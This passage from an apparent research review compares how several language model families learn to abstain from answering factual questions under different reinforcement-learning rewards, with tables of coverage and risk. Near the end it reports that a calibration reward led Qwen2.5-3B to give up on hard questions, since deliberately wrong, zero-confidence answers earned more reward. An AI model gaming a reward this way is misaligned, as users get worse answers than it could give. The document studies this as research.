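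Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Withholding answers at random lowers coverage but leaves risk the same on average, so a fair test compares the risk of two methods at the same coverage.

Accuracy on answered questions is 1 minus the risk, and has the same weakness when reported alone. *UCPO* (2026) replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on the group, and raised this accuracy from 72.0% to 79.7% in Qwen3-8B. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with UCPO on Natural Questions, it answered only 17% of the test questions.

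In the *TruthRL* results without documents, training reduced Qwen's coverage (the share of questions it answered) from 84% to 32% and its risk (the share of those answers that were wrong) from 73% to 41%. Llama's coverage fell from 85% to 52% and its risk from 62% to 40%. After training, the two models' answers were about equally reliable, but Llama answered many more questions.

The same pattern appears in models of other sizes. The table shows coverage and risk on CRAG with documents, calculated from the scores that Wei and colleagues report.

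| Model | Coverage before (%) | Coverage after (%) | Risk before (%) | Risk after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 92.1 | 70.4 | 49.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 90.5 | 54.3 | 50.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.3 | 76.0 | 47.1 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.4 | 67.7 | 43.9 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 83.3 | 76.4 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The two 3B models finish within a point of each other in risk, as do the 7B and 8B models, but the Llama model answers more questions at both sizes. The 3B models also start with similar coverage and risk, so greater initial knowledge can't easily explain why Llama's coverage is 16 points higher after training. Llama may, however, have improved more at reading the documents.

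### Better answers or better abstentions?

Abstention training can lower risk without making a model better at deciding when to abstain. On CRAG questions that name the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger, training cut Llama's wrong answers from 39.8% to 16.5%, while its abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Correct answers rose from about 50% to 69%, which accounts for most of the drop in wrong answers.

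Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects with an exact formula. If a model would be wrong on a share r₀ of questions when it answers all of them, its risk at coverage c after training is

$$
r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}
$$

G_ans measures how much training improved the model's answers. To calculate it, subtract the number of correct answers that training made wrong from the number of wrong answers it corrected, then divide the result by the number of questions the model still answers. G_dis measures how well the model chooses when to abstain, and is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the starting model would have got wrong.

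Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is wrong on about 39.8% of TriviaQA questions. After training with the ternary reward, it answers 72.7% of the questions. Dividing 39.8 by 72.7 gives 54.7%. Better answering lowers this by 6.1 percentage points and better abstaining lowers it by another 32.4, leaving a risk of 16.2%.

The researchers compared this training with selective answering, in which the untrained model answers everything and a separate measure of confidence determines which answers to withhold. The simplest measure is the average probability of the answer's tokens. For semantic entropy, a more elaborate measure, they sampled ten more responses, grouped those with the same meaning and treated disagreement between the groups as a sign of uncertainty. For each measure, they set the cut-off so that coverage matched the trained model's.

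The starting model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that the models trained to abstain declined to answer. The figure was 84.6% when semantic entropy was used to decide which answers to withhold, and 59.5% when token probability was used. These are averages over three models and three sets of factual questions. Training therefore made the models no better at choosing when to abstain than semantic entropy, an external measure. The remaining advantage of training came from better answers, which lowered risk by 5.1 points on average.

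This holds for both families. The figures for semantic entropy and the trained models are 78.5% and 78.6% for Llama, 89.0% and 88.4% for Qwen2.5, and 86.4% and 85.8% for Qwen3-8B. Llama makes fewer mistakes to begin with, so a larger share of whatever it withholds is bound to be correct. Its lower figures therefore don't mean that it abstains less accurately.

If the benefit lies in answering, a developer could train a model only for accuracy and add the confidence measure afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried this, measuring confidence with a probe on the model's activations. The table compares the risk of the three approaches at the coverage the ternary reward produced.

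| Model and test | Coverage (%) | Ternary reward: risk (%) | Untrained, semantic entropy: risk (%) | Accuracy training, probe: risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 50.6 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 19.7 | 29.1 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 72.7 | 16.2 | 22.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 50.5 | 37.3 | 41.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.1 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
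| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 78.1 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 77.5 | 33.6 | 40.5 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 43.4 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 90.1 | 10.8 | 13.5 | 10.8 |

Accuracy training with a probe did clearly better on Qwen3-8B, about equally well on Qwen2.5 and slightly worse on Llama. The Llama result reverses when abstaining earns a reward of +0.5 instead of 0. So far, the clearest difference is between the two generations of Qwen.

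The evaluation is more careful than *TIAR*'s. Different models judged the answers in training and in testing, and the test judge agreed with people on 91% of 300 sampled responses. In 25 of its 27 mistakes, it failed to accept a correct answer, so it probably didn't make the models look better than they were.

A probe also lets a developer choose the coverage after training. Changing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. Wei and colleagues found a larger effect from the same change on CRAG with documents, where Llama's abstention rate rose from 15.4% to 33.7%. It is unclear whether the documents caused the difference.

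### The families at equal coverage

Zhang and colleagues matched coverage between methods for the same model, but not between models. With the ternary reward, Llama answers more questions than either Qwen model on all three tests, and a smaller share of its answers are wrong. If Llama withheld its least confident answers until its coverage matched Qwen's, its risk should fall further, so Llama would still have the lower risk at equal coverage.

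Some of their measurements also happen to fall at similar coverage. The table shows the risk when a probe selects answers from the untrained models and from the models trained for accuracy. It also shows the lowest risk that perfect selection could achieve with the untrained model, calculated from the share of questions it gets right. For example, a model that answers 74% of the questions but knows only 60% of the answers must get some wrong.

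| Test and model | Coverage (%) | Untrained: risk (%) | Lowest possible (%) | Accuracy-trained: risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 8.2 | 0 | 6.0 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 76.7 | 17.1 | 12.5 | 13.4 |
| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 22.3 | 0 | 20.5 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.2 | 38.9 | 15.9 | 31.8 |
| PopQA, Qwen3-8B | 25.2 | 35.6 | 11.3 | 31.0 |
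| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2 | 31.5 | 10.5 | 28.3 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7 | 48.0 | 36.0 | 39.3 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B | 50.5 | 41.3 | 27.2 | 33.3 |

Llama has lower risk than Qwen2.5 on every test. On TriviaQA, withholding answers at random would leave untrained Llama with a risk of about 19% and Qwen2.5 with about 40%. The probe achieves 58% of the possible reduction below that level for Llama and 74% for Qwen2.5. The figures are 45% and 61% on Natural Questions, and about 65% for both models on PopQA. By this measure, the probe selects answers at least as well for Qwen2.5 as for Llama, so Llama's advantage comes from knowing more of the answers, not from recognising its own mistakes better. Qwen could have the lower risk on mathematics, where it usually knows more.

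These comparisons use confidence measures outside the model, and a model's own learned decisions about when to abstain could differ. A direct test would train both families with the ternary reward, then use a probe to withhold some of Llama's remaining answers until its coverage matched Qwen's. The probe can only lower coverage, because a model that has abstained gives no answer to restore. Zhang and colleagues added a probe in this way only to Qwen3-8B.

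Llama sometimes answers fewer questions than Qwen. With UCPO, Llama answered 26% of PopQA questions and Qwen3-8B answered 41%, but 72% of Qwen3's answers were wrong. This is probably because UCPO only trains on a group of responses if it contains both correct and wrong answers, so a model that gets a question wrong every time is never taught to abstain on it. Before training, Qwen3-8B could answer only about 22% of PopQA questions correctly, so many of its groups would contain no correct answer. Changing how the algorithm treats those groups was enough to reverse which family abstained more.

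### A larger Qwen model, trained three times

Most of these comparisons use one training run per model, but Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, repeated each run with three random seeds. They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions with a reward that depends on a confidence threshold τ given in the prompt. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ and abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds τ.

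The experiments compared four versions of reinforcement learning, which differed in the number of responses compared at once, in whether each question appeared with several thresholds, and in whether the reward followed the threshold in the prompt. None of these changes consistently improved the results. For example, making the reward follow the threshold changed the average score by +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019 with the three seeds. If the seed alone can reverse the direction of an effect, a difference of a few points between one Qwen run and one Llama run is weak evidence that the model families differ.

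The four versions showed no consistent gain over one another, but all four taught the model to abstain. On TriviaQA, the untrained model answered 79.4% of questions and was wrong on 42.9% of those, even though its prompt stated the threshold. After reinforcement learning, the four versions answered between 27.5% and 46.3% of questions and were wrong on between 22.1% and 31.0% of those.

Leaving the answering model unchanged worked better, as it often did for Zhang and colleagues. Terven and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, and withheld answers that it rated too low. Coverage was 30.9%, with a risk of only 14.5%. But the fine-tuned copy did not transfer well. On Natural Questions, every method scored below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

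An earlier phase of the study included SmolLM2-1.7B, which belongs to neither family. Its average score on TriviaQA was 0.34 higher with a reward that penalised wrong answers than with a binary reward, though still slightly below zero. The same change raised the average score by 0.17 for Qwen3-14B and 0.13 for Qwen3-1.7B. A model outside the Qwen and Llama families can therefore also learn from a penalty for wrong answers.

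### Other families and other tasks

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. Both models initially chose that option about 7% of the time. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer −1, and the reward for abstaining varied.

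| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy needed to answer (%) | Granite abstained (%) | Qwen3-4B abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 78.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 100 | 41.0 |

The second column is calculated from the rewards. Without the extra option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. Granite began to abstain on most questions when the required accuracy rose above its average, while Qwen's average stayed above the requirement throughout. As with Qwen and Llama, the two models began with similar abstention rates but ended with very different ones, and the less accurate model abstained more. The test had only about 100 questions, but a gap of 62 points is too large to be due to the choice of questions.

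Granite's results on open-ended mathematics show how much the starting abstention rate matters. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, and reinforcement learning alone lowered that to zero. After Jha and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples that included "I don't know", reinforcement learning produced abstention rates of 39% to 44%.

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence scores can accidentally create an abstention threshold. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, to state a confidence c with each answer. One of their reward functions gives 1 − 2(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −2c² for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability p and states c = p receives 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever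 p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives 0, so the model gets a higher average reward by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong.

Qwen2.5-3B apparently gave up more often on hard questions. On HotpotQA questions with some source passages removed, its accuracy on the hardest group was 9.6% with this reward and 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone. On the easiest group, it was 53.0% and 62.7%. With rewards of this kind, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" and reported no confidence, although the reward did not explicitly cover abstaining.

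Tan and colleagues also tested rewards designed to push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence. These had similar effects on the Qwen models and on Gemma, except that Qwen3-4B often broke the required format on one set of mathematics problems. The experiments did not include Llama.

Stored knowledge matters less when a passage supplies the facts. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on questions about what was true at a particular time, with "No Answer" as the correct reply to unanswerable ones. Reinforcement learning improved its detection of unanswerable questions by 20% over supervised fine-tuning alone. The trained model's rate of exactly correct answers was 3.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's on the easy version of the test and 5.8 points higher on the hard version. But *When Silence Is Golden* found that reinforcement learning, like supervised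 fine-tuning, can make a model overconfident.

The study did not include a Llama model. Training one on the same passages would compare the two families more fairly than testing them on questions answered from memory, because both models would be given the same facts.
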